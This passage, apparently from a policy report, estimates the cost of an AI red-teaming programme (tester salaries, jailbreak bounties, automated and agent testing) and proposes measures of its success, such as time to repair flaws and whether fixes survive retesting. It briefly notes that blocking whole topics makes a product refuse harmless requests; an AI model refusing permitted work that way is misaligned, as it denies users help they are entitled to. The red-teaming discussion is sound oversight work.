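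The cost of the testers is the least certain figure. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the median pay of information security analysts at $124,910 in 2024, or around $180,000 with benefits. Ten testers at that rate would cost $1.8 million and bring the total down to $7.8 million. But a programme would have to compete with the pay at private AI labs, where most of the talent is. A cost of $400,000 each is plausible for specialists in biology or computer security, but probably too high for the whole team.

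Bounties of $20,000 look reasonable for serious flaws. They are below the maximum that OpenAI and Anthropic offer for a biology jailbreak, and above the $13,750 that each winning team earned on average in Anthropic's 2025 contest. At the average Google paid per report at its Tokyo event, the same $1 million would pay for about 175 reports.

The $5 million could pay for ten outside contracts at $450,000, about the average grant in the second round of the AI Safety Fund, and leave $500,000 for computing. Running 50,000 automated conversations every week and again after each of 26 updates would cost $390,000 at 10 cents per conversation. Agents cost more to test because they may work on one task for an hour. If each run cost $5, the same schedule would cost $19.5 million, so the company would have to run far fewer tests on agents.

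The budget leaves out several large costs:

- The engineers who repair the flaws, and the sales the company loses when it withdraws a feature.
- Staff to read flagged conversations and reply to outside reports.
- Cover at night and weekends. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one tester on duty at all times takes at least five people, half of the team.
- Care for the testers. Sinha and colleagues recommend recovery services for people who test for psychological harms.
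- The tests that deployers run on their own products, and any contribution to a clearinghouse.

It also covers much less than the embedded evaluators at Anthropic will. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest an average of at least 20 times this budget a year, though their work includes models that the public hasn't used.

The same $10 million probably wouldn't be enough for both products either. Testing for a known jailbreak costs the same however many customers a product has, but a chatbot with 500 million users has more languages to cover, more reports to answer and more flagged conversations to read than one with 10 million. The 0.02% figure shows that a large company could afford much more than $10 million, not that $10 million is the right amount.

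### Measuring whether it works

The number of flaws a company finds is a poor measure of success, because a company that pays for more testing will find more. If a clearinghouse published how many jailbreaks testers had found in each model, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest, the company with the most generous bounty could look the least safe. Three other measures work better, though companies could manipulate all of them.

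The time from report to repair matters because every day of delay exposes more users. A company could make this time look shorter by counting only from when it accepts a report, or by closing difficult reports as "not a flaw". It could also publish the median instead of the mean. If it repairs nine flaws in two days each and takes 200 days over the tenth, the median is two days and the mean is almost 22. The company should count from when the report arrives and also publish the age of its oldest unrepaired flaw. Blocking a whole topic can also close a report quickly, so testers should track how often the product refuses harmless requests.

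The share of repairs that survive retesting shows how often engineers fixed the problem rather than only blocking one wording of it. A company could inflate this figure by retesting with only the original prompt or by making too few attempts. An attack that works 5% of the time will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time, even if nobody has repaired anything. To prevent this, a tester from outside the company could choose new wordings and base the number of attempts on how often the original attack worked. The retest should be repeated after the next update, which may undo the repair.

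A company can see what its own testing misses by comparing the severity of the flaws that staff and outsiders find. If outsiders report eight of the ten worst flaws in a year, the staff are probably testing the wrong things. But a company can make its staff look better by cutting its bounties, so that fewer outsiders take part, or by grading outsiders' reports as less severe. An independent grader who doesn't know where a report came from would prevent biased grading. The effect of cutting bounties is harder to detect, so the company should publish how many outsiders took part and how much it paid them alongside the comparison. Having no serious outside reports is much more reassuring if 500 people were looking than if five were.
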